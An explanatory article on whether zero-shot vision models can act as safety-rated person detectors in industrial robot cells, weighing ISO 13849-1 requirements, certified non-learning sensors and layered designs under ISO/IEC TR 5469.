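# Zero-shot perception models in safety-rated industrial control

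## How machine safety functions work and what a zero-shot model would change

Industrial machines can crush, cut and burn the people who work near them, and the machine's own controls provide part of the protection. A gate switch stops the machine when someone opens the gate. A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, stops a press when a hand breaks a beam. Engineers call these safety functions. ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the controls behind them, defines a safety function as a function of the machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk (as quoted by IDEC, a maker of industrial switches). A safety function is safety-rated when its builder has designed and assessed it to a stated grade of reliability. Functional safety is the discipline that deals with these grades.

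Zero-shot perception models are large vision models pretrained on huge collections of images and text. They find objects that a user names in ordinary words, without any training on images from the site. They are a type of foundation model, which learns from broad, mixed data and then transfers to many tasks. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, which is about models that move robots, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) think this transfer is most attractive in plants that make many products in small numbers, because it saves engineering work at each changeover. The same benefit applies to perception. In a plant that rearranges its floor every month, engineers could type an object's name instead of photographing and labeling everything again.

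It is hard to say whether a zero-shot model can serve as a safety-rated sensor, mainly because nobody can list in advance the scenes in which it will fail to detect a person.

### A robot cell with a camera

In a robot cell at the end of a packing line, for example, an arm bolted to the floor lifts boxes from a conveyor and stacks them on a pallet. A fence closes three sides of the cell. The fourth stays open because a worker walks in about twice an hour, for a minute each time, to straighten a box or fetch a full pallet. A camera above the open side films the floor, and a computer passes each image to an open-vocabulary detector, a zero-shot model that draws bounding boxes around whatever its user has typed in, in this case "person". The arm slows down if the detector detects a person in the outer part of the floor and stops if it detects one close to the arm.

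*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook on ISO 13849-1 from the research institute of the German accident insurers, divides a safety function into detection, processing and switching, performed by a sensor, a logic unit and an actuator. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built such a chain at Siemens. A light curtain covers the open side of their cell and sends its signal through a fail-safe input module to a fail-safe controller, an industrial computer that checks itself for faults. The controller sends the stop command to the robot by radio. If the radio link drops, the robot still stops, because a missing message counts as a stop command.

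The camera cell keeps the controller and the drives but replaces the light curtain with a camera, a graphics processor and a model. The model outputs a bounding box in image coordinates. Other software converts the bottom edge of the box to a floor position and checks which zone it is in. The controller then commands the drives either to stay under a speed limit (safely-limited speed) or to brake and then switch off the motor torque (safe stop 1).

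Ding and colleagues work with a humanoid, and their main point is that cutting the power makes a walking robot fall, so the usual safe state becomes a hazard. A bolted arm with brakes is safe without power, so the remaining concern is whether the stop command arrives in time.

Suppose the camera and the detector take 0.2 seconds, the controller 0.05 and the brakes 0.75. ISO 13855, the standard for placing safeguards, uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so the worker covers 1.6 metres in the one second before the arm is still, and the stop zone must reach at least that far out. If the detector needs two more pictures before its score for the worker is high enough, at five pictures a second, the worker covers another 0.64 metres, so a late detection can do the same harm as a missed one.

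A builder has to write much of this down before designing anything. DGUV's *Vierte Ausgabe der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the German insurers' overview of the current edition of the standard, lists the entries for each safety function, including the triggering event, the reaction, the permitted response time, the operating modes in which it must be active, the behaviour on loss of power and the conditions for a restart. For the cell, most of these are routine, but the triggering event is not. With a light curtain it would read "an opaque object interrupts a beam"; with the detector it reads "a person enters the stop zone". Both usually describe the same event, but an engineer can check the first with a rod and a tape measure. Checking the second means settling what a person can look like from above, in every posture, garment and light that will occur in the plant.

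A machine may also have stop functions that are not counted in its safety assessment. Ding and colleagues' humanoid has a laser-based obstacle stop, but they exclude it from the safety claim because nobody has established its performance level, its fault detection or its independence from the rest of the system.

### How risk assessment sets the required level

A risk assessment under ISO 12100, the basic standard for safe machine design, determines how reliable the stop function must be. The designer first defines the machine's limits, including the space it takes up, its service life, its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as attempts to defeat the safeguards. The designer then lists the hazards in every phase of the machine's life, including cleaning and fault-finding as well as normal running. For each hazard, the designer estimates the severity and likelihood of harm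 with no protective measures in place, and judges whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the designer follows a fixed order of remedies, which ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the fourth edition of ISO 13849-1, adopts from ISO 12100. The designer removes the hazard by design if possible, then adds safeguards, which include safety functions, and only then relies on instructions and warnings. In the cell, the designer would choose a lighter, slower arm before adding any sensor, if that arm could still lift the boxes.

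The required performance level (PL), on a scale from a to e, then depends on whether the injury would heal, whether people enter the danger zone often or stay there long, and whether they could get out of the way. According to Hauke and colleagues, exposure is frequent when people enter more than once every 15 minutes, and long when they spend more than a twentieth of the operating time inside. A blow from the arm can kill, the worker enters twice an hour for a minute, and the arm moves too fast to dodge, so the required level is PL d. It would be PL e if the worker entered every ten minutes, or PL c if the arm were instead slow enough for anyone to step aside.

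ISO concedes that every method of this sort gives varying results because its criteria are subjective. A designer may lower the level by one if a hazardous event is improbable, for instance because comparable machines have a good accident record, but not below the level of those machines. If a standard for a particular type of machine sets the level, that standard takes precedence. ISO 10218 is such a standard for industrial robots, so the builder of a real cell would check it first.

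Each level corresponds to a band of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 62061, its offshoot for machinery, grade the same quantity in safety integrity levels (SILs). Machinery uses SILs 1 to 3. Hauke and colleagues compare the two scales and report a 2012–2013 international survey in which 90% of 715 respondents worked with ISO 13849-1, which is why PL is the more familiar scale in machine building.

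| PL | SIL | PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | Years of continuous running per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |

The figure applies to the whole chain, and the PFH values of its parts are added together. In a Siemens reference design that Ding and colleagues cite, the input module, processor and output module of a fail-safe controller have a combined PFH of 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 0.5 per cent of the upper limit for PL d. Conventional logic therefore leaves nearly all of the allowance for the sensor and the drives. In the camera cell, the model would also have to fit within that allowance, and whether anyone could show that it does is a separate statistical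 problem.

### Category, diagnostic coverage and common causes

A performance level requires a suitable control structure as well as a low PFH. The standard grades this structure as category B, 1, 2, 3 or 4, based on how the controls behave when something in them fails.

Categories B and 1 have a single channel and depend on the choice of components for safety. One fault can disable the function, so they reach at most PL b and PL c respectively. Category 2 adds a device that tests the channel at intervals, and reaches at most PL d. Because the function can fail unnoticed between tests, the tests must normally run at least a hundred times as often as the function is used. If people enter twice an hour, that means a test every 18 seconds. Alternatively, the test can run when the function is needed, if it is quick enough to stop the machine before anyone is harmed. Categories 3 and 4 usually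 have two channels, so that no single fault disables the function, and in category 4 the controls must also detect a fault before others can accumulate. A computer running a detector cannot qualify for category 1, which requires well-tried components and excludes complex ones. DGUV points out that the 2023 edition turned this exclusion from a remark into a requirement.

Diagnostic coverage measures how well the built-in tests detect dangerous failures. *PL Parameters*, a guide from the sensor maker Keyence, defines it as the rate of dangerous failures that the tests detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. Coverage below 60% counts as none, from 60% to below 90% as low, from 90% to below 99% as medium, and 99% or above as high.

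Common-cause failure is the weak point of any two-channel design, because heat, dirt or a voltage surge can disable both channels at once. The standard lists eight typical countermeasures, such as keeping the cables of the two channels apart or building the channels with different technologies, and awards points for them. A design needs at least 65 of the 100 points.

All three ideas apply to the camera cell, but only partly. Suppose the builder adds a second camera and runs the same model on a second computer. If one processor fails, the other channel still stops the arm. But if the model gives a low score to a worker bent double over a pallet, it is likely to do so in both channels at once, despite the slightly different camera angles. Software can also test the model every few seconds by feeding it a stored picture of a person and checking that it returns a box. This will reveal a failed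 processor or corrupted memory, but not the low score for the bent worker, which can occur when the hardware is working properly. The coverage ratio needs all dangerous failures in its denominator, and nobody has that figure for missed detections.

### Random hardware failure and systematic failure

Functional safety distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. Random hardware failures come from wear and chance in physical parts, such as a transistor burning out or a contact welding shut. Nobody can predict which unit will fail or when, but the failure rate over thousands of units is steady enough to use in calculating PFH. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, the specification or the data. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI systems, uses the definition from IEC 61508, which says that the failure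 follows deterministically from its cause and that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like can remove it. The usual case is a programming error, which recurs in every copy of the product whenever the triggering conditions recur.

When safety functions consisted only of hardware, engineers worried mainly about random failures. As software took over, the emphasis shifted to systematic failures. ISO 13849-1 provides no calculation for these and relies instead on written specifications, reviews, tests and a clean separation between safety software and the rest. Hauke and colleagues warn that even the best failure figures are worthless if designers neglect the fundamentals, for example by using a product in the wrong environment. DGUV notes that the software clause of the standard's 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for artificial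 intelligence.

A missed detection is a systematic failure. A model whose weights stay fixed after training gives the same picture the same score every time, apart from rounding differences between processors. But the scene varies. Two pictures of the same worker taken a tenth of a second apart differ in thousands of pixels, and a small difference can move the score across the threshold. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026), in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, a bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, contrast deterministic safety controls with probabilistic learned ones and hold that identical inputs may lead to different outputs. This seems misleading for a model with fixed weights, even though its score looks like a probability.

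A failure rate for missed detections applies only to a particular mix of scenes, so it can't be treated like the failure rate of a transistor, even though the misses look random from the outside. When the mix changes (new overalls, a skylight, winter), the rate may change too, although nothing in the cell has worn out. Researchers call such a difference between test images and images in use a distribution shift.

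### How an open-vocabulary detector works

An ordinary detector learns a fixed list of classes from labelled pictures. An open-vocabulary detector instead takes a text prompt describing what to find. Its image encoder turns each candidate region of the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding of the same length. Training on captioned pictures moves the embeddings of matching regions and words closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart. The embedding of "person" therefore ends up near those of regions that look like what the captions called a person.

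How near is a matter of simple geometry. If *u* is the embedding of a region and *v* that of the prompt, a common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The software then converts similarities into scores. One common way is to let the labels compete. The score of "person" is its exponentiated similarity, divided by the sum of the same expression over all labels:

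p(person) = exp(100 · s_person) / Σ exp(100 · s_label)

The factor 100 stands for a scale the model learns in training. The detector reports a person if p reaches a threshold and otherwise reports nothing.

In a hypothetical example, a worker in grey overalls bends over a pallet, and the region around the worker has a similarity of 0.24 to "person" and 0.20 to "background". This gives "person" a score of 0.98, above the threshold of 0.5, so the arm stops. Someone in production then adds the label "stack of boxes" so that the same camera can count boxes. The region has a similarity of 0.26 to the new label, which lowers the score for "person" to 0.12, and the arm keeps moving even though the worker, camera and lighting haven't changed. Other detectors score each label independently, so a new label doesn't affect the score for "person". But the software often keeps only the highest-scoring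 label for each bounding box, so the worker would still be labelled a stack of boxes.

The wording of the prompt has a similar effect. Suppose the engineer removes the extra label and replaces "person" with "worker in a helmet", and the similarity drops from 0.24 to 0.22. The score is now 0.88, which is above a threshold of 0.5 but below one of 0.9.

A lower threshold produces fewer missed detections but more false alarms, and when a coat on a hook stops the line, somebody raises the threshold again. Which error is dangerous depends on the task. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson built a gate camera that distinguishes authorised from unauthorised people, where letting the wrong person in is dangerous and refusing the right one is a nuisance. They keep the model's output separate from the rule that turns it into an action, which is good practice because the rule is the part an engineer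 can read. In the robot cell, the dangerous error is a missed detection, and the rule consists of the prompt, the label list and the threshold.

That makes these three settings safety-related parameters, although anyone with a keyboard could change them. ISO 13849-1 already requires that only authorised people change software settings of this sort, and that they document each change. Those rules very likely cover a typed prompt too.

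### Reacting to any object and recognising a person

Light curtains and laser scanners detect objects but do not distinguish a person from a pallet. A light curtain sends beams from a row of emitters to a row of receivers. If the curtain has a resolution of 30 millimetres, any opaque object thicker than that interrupts a beam, wherever it enters. A laser scanner sweeps a pulsed beam across a plane near the floor and times the echoes. An echo from inside the protected field stops the machine.

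Because the safeguard responds to anything that blocks its light, every pallet that leaves the packing cell would stop the arm. Builders often use muting, which briefly switches the safeguard off while material passes, but muting needs some other way to tell a pallet from a person. A detector that reports people and ignores pallets would avoid both the stops and the muting, which is much of its commercial appeal. But responding to any obstruction also protects workers with an unusual posture or appearance, since someone who crawls, wears a costume or carries a tarpaulin over the head still blocks the light.

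Conventional devices have their limits. A light curtain is useless against flying debris, as Hauke and colleagues remark, and once a worker has walked through it the beams are clear again, which is why a restart needs a manual reset after everyone has left. Engineers know these limits, though, and they can write the failures of the device itself into a table. Part of one might look like this:

| Failure in the light curtain | Effect | Usual measure |
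|---|---|---|
| An emitter goes dark | The receiver gets no light and the machine stops | None; the failure is safe |
| A receiver sticks at "light present" | A blocked beam causes no stop | The curtain pulses its emitters and checks that each receiver follows |
| One of two output switches sticks closed | That switch no longer stops the machine | The other switch does, and a cross-check prevents a restart |
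| A shiny surface reflects light around a hand | The beam arrives although the hand is in the way | Minimum distance between the beams and reflective surfaces |
| The supply voltage surges | Both channels may fail together | Surge protection; loss of power means a stop |

No such table lists every possible fault. Hauke and colleagues say that the number of theoretically possible faults is unlimited, and the standard lets engineers exclude faults that are technically improbable or that general experience rules out. New components may need new entries. In practice the table can still be treated as complete, because nearly every row starts from a part or a known physical influence on it, and a part can fail in only a few ways: it breaks the circuit, shorts it, sticks or drifts.

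For the detector, the camera and the computer have rows of the same kind, such as a frozen picture, a dirty lens or a memory error. The row "person present, all parts in order, no report" is harder to fill in because its causes are scenes, not faults. The worker might be bent double, half hidden behind boxes, lying on the floor after a fall, or carrying a panel the size of a door. Low sun might flare on a reflective vest, or shrink-wrap might hang between the worker and the camera. These are guesses from common sense, and some may be no problem for a given model. The scene that does cause a miss may be one that no person would find difficult. Engineers can't find such scenes by checking how each part might fail, and they can't read them off the model's many millions of weights.

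The function has open-ended failure modes, meaning that its designers cannot list every way it can fail, because failures depend on how well a learned model matches the scenes it meets. ISO/IEC describe the same difficulty when they list the lack of a specification written in advance and the limits of test coverage among the obstacles to verification. They add that a model is wrong where its training data leave out important cases, and that more data on common situations can bias it against rare ones that still occur. With a zero-shot model, the builder of the cell did not choose the training data.

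The engineer could fill in a single row, "missed detection, any cause", and measure how often it happens. I would not dismiss this approach, but it depends entirely on which scenes are chosen for the measurement. ISO defines a performance level as the ability to perform a safety function under foreseeable conditions, so somebody has to specify those conditions. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson do so by fixing the camera's viewpoint, the surroundings and the group of people, and by admitting only images taken within those limits. Declaring operating conditions in this way shortens the list of scenes, but opinions divide on whether it shortens the list enough.

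ISO/IEC's report covers AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and it notes that some standards forbid AI. The detector in the robot cell therefore has three possible uses. It can stay out of the safety function and only help production. It can operate behind conventional safeguards, so that a scanner or another rated device still stops the arm when the detector does not report the worker. Or it can be certified for a bounded task, with declared operating conditions and evidence that it reaches the required level within them.

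## The case for keeping learned perception out of safety functions

Michael Bearman makes one of the plainest cases for leaving a detector out of the safety function in *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, July 2026). He is chief legal and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, which sells autonomous mobile robots for moving materials (EHS Today author page, *Michael Bearman*). He would let AI plan a robot's route, learn from repeated trips and steer around congestion, but not decide whether the robot stops before it reaches a worker. He says a separate safety layer should decide that from proximity, speed limits and sensor thresholds, using "defined, verifiable logic rather than probabilistic judgment".

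Bearman argues mainly that nobody fully understands how an AI-based safety system will behave in every situation, so it has no true fail-safe. This unpredictability is an inconvenience when a chatbot invents a citation, but it can injure someone when the system is in a 3,000-pound vehicle. Bearman adds that a high performance level requires a safety system that works whether or not the navigation model has interpreted its surroundings correctly.

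That last point excludes less than Bearman wants. It rules out using the navigation model as the safeguard, but a second model with its own camera and computer would also be independent of navigation. Excluding the second model too requires an argument about learned detectors in general.

A detector with fixed weights is deterministic, which weakens the argument, often made in the industry, that AI should be kept out of safety functions because it is probabilistic. David Brandt, chief technology officer of Teradyne Robotics, the group that includes the robot maker Universal Robots, draws this contrast in Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* (September 2026). He explains the slow progress of AI in robot safety partly by saying that safety is deterministic and AI is probabilistic. He does not want to keep AI out for good, and is looking at making it responsible for virtual fences that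 a robot cannot cross. A better argument for keeping learned perception out starts from the specification.

### The specification argument

To verify a safety function, an engineer compares its behavior with a specification, which must be written without referring to the device itself. A light curtain, for example, must detect every opaque object thicker than its resolution. One rod is enough to check this at any given spot, because anything thicker blocks at least as much light.

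The Norwegian company Sonair uses a similar stand-in for people. According to the *ADAR One user manual*, Sonair used a cylinder 70 millimetres across, wrapped in two layers of corduroy, to prove that its ADAR One ultrasonic sensor detects a leg. A cylinder of 155 millimetres represents a torso. Under general technical rules, the thinner cylinder corresponds to the lower leg of anyone over 14. Larger cylinders return stronger echoes, so a sensor that detects the thin cylinder at a given distance should also detect a thicker leg there.

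Nobody has a rule of this kind for "person" in a camera picture. A colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers. Let x be those numbers, f(x) the model's answer and S(x) the right answer, with 1 for "person present" and 0 for "no person". Verification would mean showing that

f(x) = 1 for every x in D with S(x) = 1

where D is the set of pictures that can occur under the declared operating conditions. A computer can calculate f for any picture. But S has no formula. It exists only in the judgement of people who look at pictures one by one and label them, and D is no better defined, since its limits are phrases such as "ordinary work clothing". Nor can engineers rank pictures as they can rank rods by thickness. A correct answer on one picture guarantees nothing about the next, even if the next one shows the same worker larger and in better light. However long the testing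 goes on, the engineer has checked a list of pictures and still has no rule to check.

Any fault that the tests miss is a systematic failure, which recurs whenever the same conditions do. Suppose a detector misses the person in 10 of 10,000 test pictures, or one in a thousand. The worker in the packing cell enters 16 times in an eight-hour shift, so if the misses were spread evenly, the detector would miss that worker about once in 62 shifts. But if all ten pictures show someone bent double over the far corner of a pallet, and the worker goes in to straighten boxes in that corner, the arm could keep moving on every visit.

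Assessors of conventional sensors already treat hardware faults and design errors separately. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for the ADAR One sensor gives a PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which comes from internal faults. Of the 2,951 dangerous failures expected in a billion hours, the sensor's own tests catch 2,801 (a diagnostic coverage of 95%), and the remaining 150 make up the PFH. exida covers design errors under "systematic capability", for which the manufacturer must meet requirements on its design process. Nearly all of a zero-shot model's misses would be design errors, and the builder would have to answer for the design of a model that another company had trained.

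The argument is limited because conventional safety functions also have gaps in their specifications. Bearman gives the example of a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre that punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. The robot had done what its designers intended, but the safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying. Bearman recommends a risk assessment of each site, which ANSI R15.08 Part 2, an American standard for mobile robots, now requires of the organisations that deploy them.

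Engineers can usually do more about a gap like this once they know about it. Fur and faux fur absorb sound, so Sonair can name them in advance and require tests wherever people might wear them. Engineers can't draw up a similar list of things to avoid from a miss that nobody can explain.

The missing specification also leaves open how often a detector would miss someone in practice. The rate could be very low, and the proposal to certify a model for a bounded task depends on measuring it. *The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, reaches a milder conclusion than Bearman does. It argues that existing safety processes remain valid for autonomous systems but need additional methods, especially for perception based on machine learning.

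### Certified sensors that recognise nobody

Builders also have less reason to accept a detector that nobody can fully verify if rated sensors can already guard a three-dimensional space without identifying what enters it.

The usual safeguard on mobile robots is a laser scanner, which covers only a single plane. Wessling (2026), in *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified*, quotes Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, as saying that the scanner detects a person's legs but misses someone leaning in towards the robot, so builders compensate with large safety margins and low speeds. Sandven has a commercial interest because Sonair sells a 3D sensor, but the scanner's geometric limitation is not in dispute.

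Pilz, a German maker of safety equipment, had a three-dimensional alternative, SafetyEYE, in about 2007. According to *Pilz unveils SafetyEYE 3D vision-based safety system*, three cameras film the area and a computer works out a three-dimensional image, which it compares with zones that the user has configured. The usual way to get depth from several cameras is to measure how far a point shifts between two pictures:

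distance = focal length × spacing of the cameras / shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 20 centimetres apart, a spot on the floor four metres directly below shifts by 50 pixels between the two images. If an object a metre tall stands there, its top is three metres away and shifts by 67 pixels. The computer can therefore detect that a zone is occupied without identifying the object. Industrie Online's *SafetyEYE security camera system* likewise describes the product as signalling when objects enter protection and warning spaces.

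*UK launch for SafetyEYE vision-based machinery safety* reports that DaimlerChrysler developed the image-processing algorithms. The first installation was on the Mercedes C-Class production line. None of these accounts mentions a trained model, and the geometry can be computed without one. Pilz's *Safe camera systems*, a general overview, lists "object recognition" as a processing step, but that can mean hand-written rules or learned ones.

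Sonair's sensor sends out between 13 and 18 sound pulses a second, and an array of receivers picks up the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance, and slight differences in its arrival time across the array give the direction. Software turns each sufficiently strong echo into a point, and if a point lies inside the protective zone, the sensor switches off its two safety outputs. The nearest part of any object faces the sensor squarely and reflects sound straight back, whatever posture a person is in. Sonair says in *Your questions, our answers* that the sensor "does not do object classification". The process it describes relies on timing, geometry and echo strength, with no learned component.

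ADAR One could probably do the job in the packing cell. Its response time ranges from 112 to 539 milliseconds, depending on the settings. If the slowest setting replaces the camera's 0.2 seconds, the whole chain takes 1.34 seconds and the worker covers 2.1 metres before the arm stops. Sonair's *ADAR One Technical Datasheet* (2026) lists a detection range for legs of 2.5 metres straight ahead, which leaves less than 0.4 metres for the extra margin Sonair requires. At the fastest setting, the worker covers only about 1.5 metres.

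Sandven's account of the certification also bears on the specification argument. The standard for protective sensors, IEC 61496, defines detection in optical terms that barely apply to sound, so Sonair used IEC 62998, a newer standard that isn't tied to one technology, and worked out how to prove detection acoustically. An assessor can therefore accept a new way of sensing if its maker can find a physical stand-in for a person, such as Sonair's corduroy cylinder, but the makers of a learned detector have no equivalent.

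SR-1, from the American company Sensory Robotics, uses a time-of-flight sensor, which measures distance by timing reflected light. The round trip to an object three metres away takes 20 nanoseconds. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026), a company release, describes a robot that slows as a person approaches and stops if "someone or something" gets too close. SR-1's PFH of 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ uses 17% of the allowance for PL d, compared with 15% for ADAR One, so either device leaves ample room for the controller and the drives.

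Whether SR-1 contains a learned component is unclear. The words "someone or something" suggest a device that reacts to any object. But Robotics & Automation News (2026) describes a smart control system that "understands its surroundings", and the company's chief operating officer, Mark Gagas, says in fineeng.eu's *Competitive Advantage* that SR-1 can ignore known vehicles while still protecting people. These descriptions could be marketing language for a system that uses only geometric rules. Until the company explains how SR-1 identifies a vehicle, SR-1 is poor evidence that certified sensing can do without learning, and SafetyEYE and ADAR One are better evidence.

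A fourth device, the safeVisionary2 time-of-flight camera from the sensor maker SICK, has a lower rating, according to Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* (2026). The robot-arm maker Techman Robot lists it as an accessory for indoor use.

| Device | Rating | Reach | Other limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyEYE | PL d, SIL 2, category 3 | About 72 square metres | Needs at least 300 lux; detects arms only from a mounting height of up to 4 m | Industrie Online |
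| ADAR One | PL d, SIL 2, category 2 | Torso to 3 m, legs to 2.5 m | Weak echoes from fur, foam and sharp edges; objects no faster than 5 m/s | Sonair |
| SR-1 | PL d, category 3 | Not given in the launch release | Not given in the launch release | Vision Systems Design |
| safeVisionary2 | PL c | 4 m | Indoor use; field of 68° by 42° | Drives & Controls, Techman Robot |

Three-dimensional sensors also leave gaps that depend on how people install them. In its guidance on using these sensors around robots, DGUV warns that someone may get in underneath unnoticed if the detection zone begins more than 200 millimetres above the reference plane, a gap an engineer can find with a tape measure.

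### Needless stops and bypassed safeguards

If a pallet leaves the packing cell every ten minutes and stops it for half a minute each time, the cell loses 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift, or 5% of production, and somebody will be tempted to tape over the sensor or bridge its output. The sensor then protects nobody, and its PFH does not include the chance that staff will bypass it. A detector that occasionally misses a worker might therefore prevent more injuries than a better-rated sensor that has been bypassed. Gagas claims that SR-1 has reduced nuisance stops for early customers, but gives no figures.

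Those who would keep learned models out can answer that better zones remove many of these stops. ADAR One stores up to 128 zone layouts, and a controller can switch between them through safe inputs, so the protective zone could shrink around the exit for the few seconds a pallet takes to pass. Users can also mark exclusion zones around fixed objects. With either remedy, however, a person inside the excluded space does not trigger the stop. Slowing the arm when something enters an outer warning zone is gentler, but it does not count towards safety on this sensor because the warning outputs have no performance level.

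Letting a camera model decide when the object at the exit is a pallet, and suspending the sensor only then, would put the model back into the safety function. If it mistook a crouching worker for a pallet, it would switch off the protection. The same concern applies to ignoring known vehicles when software identifies them by shape, because the system could mistake a person for a vehicle and fail to stop. The system needs no recognition if each vehicle reports its position over a rated link.

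The bypass objection is a good reason to design zones carefully. Without figures on how often needless stops lead staff to defeat sensors, it is a weaker reason to replace those sensors with a learned model.

### Machines that work outdoors

The practical argument is weakest outdoors. Sonair designed its ADAR One sensor for indoor use and says that heavy rain and fog shorten its range. Pepperl+Fuchs, another German sensor maker, does offer radar and ultrasonic sensors for harsh conditions, which reach PL c with a fail-safe controller and PL d in a two-channel design.

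Even a tough sensor would keep an excavator or tractor from working if it stopped the machine for any object in front of it, because an excavator has to push its bucket into a heap of earth and a tractor has to drive through a crop. To protect a person standing beside the heap, the machine must be able to distinguish the person from the earth. Sandven says much the same of humanoid robots, which will have to distinguish people from objects and treat them differently. Sandven considers a certified sensor an obvious part of doing that, but a sensor that does not classify objects cannot do it alone.

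Tampere University reports on research by de Koning into autonomous machinery that starts from the same difficulty as Bearman but reaches a different conclusion. De Koning concludes that, because anticipating every way a hazard can arise is "practically impossible", the machine must become able to manage unforeseen events safely by itself. Human supervisors are a poor substitute, since boredom, loss of situational awareness and misplaced trust in automation make them less reliable. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* calls for standards that allow intelligent perception combined with a deterministic safety kernel, which is a form of layered design.

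An advocate of excluding learned perception from safety functions can reply that the builder should keep people away from such machines, make the machines slow enough to be harmless, or leave a driver in the cab. This position is consistent, and it is right for some sites. At others, it means giving up the automation or running it with a human supervisor whose attention wanders.

### When the alternative is no protection

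Many machines have no rated presence sensor and rely on painted lines, signs and training. A camera that recognises most of the people who walk behind a forklift and sounds an alarm might save lives there, even if it falls far short of PL d. On this view, a blanket ban would hold the camera to the standard of a light curtain, even though the actual alternative on these machines is only markings and training.

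The ban can still allow an unrated camera to give warnings, as long as the builder does not count it when deciding what other protection the machine needs. *Using AI to Improve Safety* (February 2026), guidance for companies from the law firm Morgan Lewis on AI in safety programmes, warns that an employer cannot credibly blame the absence of an alert when the system fails to flag a hazard.

People may also come to rely on the alarm. Suppose the camera misses one approach in twenty. If workers behave as before, the number of unprotected approaches falls by 95%. If they stop looking and walk behind the forklift twenty times as often, there are as many unprotected approaches as before, and the people making them are less careful. A twentyfold change is unlikely, so a camera used only to warn will often be worth having. The danger is greater when an employer removes a barrier or raises a speed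 limit because of the camera, since the camera then performs part of a safety function and no one has assessed it for that role.

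## The case for admitting models behind conventional safeguards

A camera model can influence a machine even if nobody trusts it to protect people, provided that a conventional safety function limits what its errors can do. In the packing cell, the builder would put a rated sensor across the open side, give it a stop zone large enough for the arm at full speed, and connect the detector only to the ordinary robot program. The sensor would then stop the arm even if the detector failed in a way nobody foresaw. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, leans towards architectures that tolerate failures over ones that rely only on better AI.

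The engineer would no longer have to specify what a person looks like. But whether a missed detection is harmless depends on what the builder allows the model to change.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways. The usage level describes how close the AI stands to the safety function.

| Usage level | Definition | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The AI is part of the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | The detector alone triggers the stop |
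| A2 | The AI is part of the safety-related system but cannot make its decisions automatically | A model checks the rated sensor's window for dirt and alerts maintenance staff |
| B1 | The AI serves only during development, and the resulting function can decide automatically | A learning program works out a stopping rule offline, and the controller then applies it |
| B2 | The AI serves only during development, and no automatic decision is possible | The detector finds people in old footage, and an engineer uses the results to draw the zones |
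| C | The AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The detector slows the arm before the worker reaches the stop zone |
| D | The AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | The detector counts boxes on a computer with no connection to the arm |

The definitions of B1 and B2 are terse, so those two examples are only a plausible reading.

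Level C matters most for a layered design. According to ISO/IEC, it includes AI that further reduces risk but whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. ISO/IEC's example is a technique that changes the demand rate, which is how often the safety function has to act. If the worker enters twice an hour and the detector stops the arm before 95% of those entries, the rated sensor has to stop a moving arm about once in ten hours. The builder must still design the sensor for two entries an hour, because otherwise a detector failure would become critical and the detector would no longer belong at Level C.

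Levels C and D can be hard to tell apart. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) places its AI at Level D because an independent, conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. But the AI is meant to make operators more aware of the situation. If they act early on its predictions, the shutdown system has to act less often, which resembles the example for Level C. A screen that shows a supervisor where people are standing in a plant would be hard to classify for the same reason.

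The technology class describes how far known methods can establish that the AI is safe. For Class I, developers can use existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that make up for what they lack. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. One product can contain components from several classes. ISO/IEC place the C++ libraries underneath a neural network in Class I, but consider the deep learning model itself more likely to belong in Class II or III.

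Class I technology can follow existing standards at every usage level. Class II needs additional requirements at Levels A1 to C, and ISO/IEC knew of no suitable methods for Class III at those levels. All three classes are acceptable at Level D, the only level where the scheme allows the AI to keep learning in operation.

One of ISO/IEC's worked examples resembles the robot cell. A warehouse robot's cameras feed a neural network that estimates depth, other software builds a three-dimensional view, and the robot stops if the view shows a safety violation. ISO/IEC rate the network A1 and Class II. But this case is easier than recognising a person, because an engineer can check the network's distance estimates with a tape measure. A second example, a road vehicle's camera network, raises the question of how to specify a pedestrian's appearance. ISO/IEC also put it in Class II, partly because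 its developers can specify the data set and the labelling rules.

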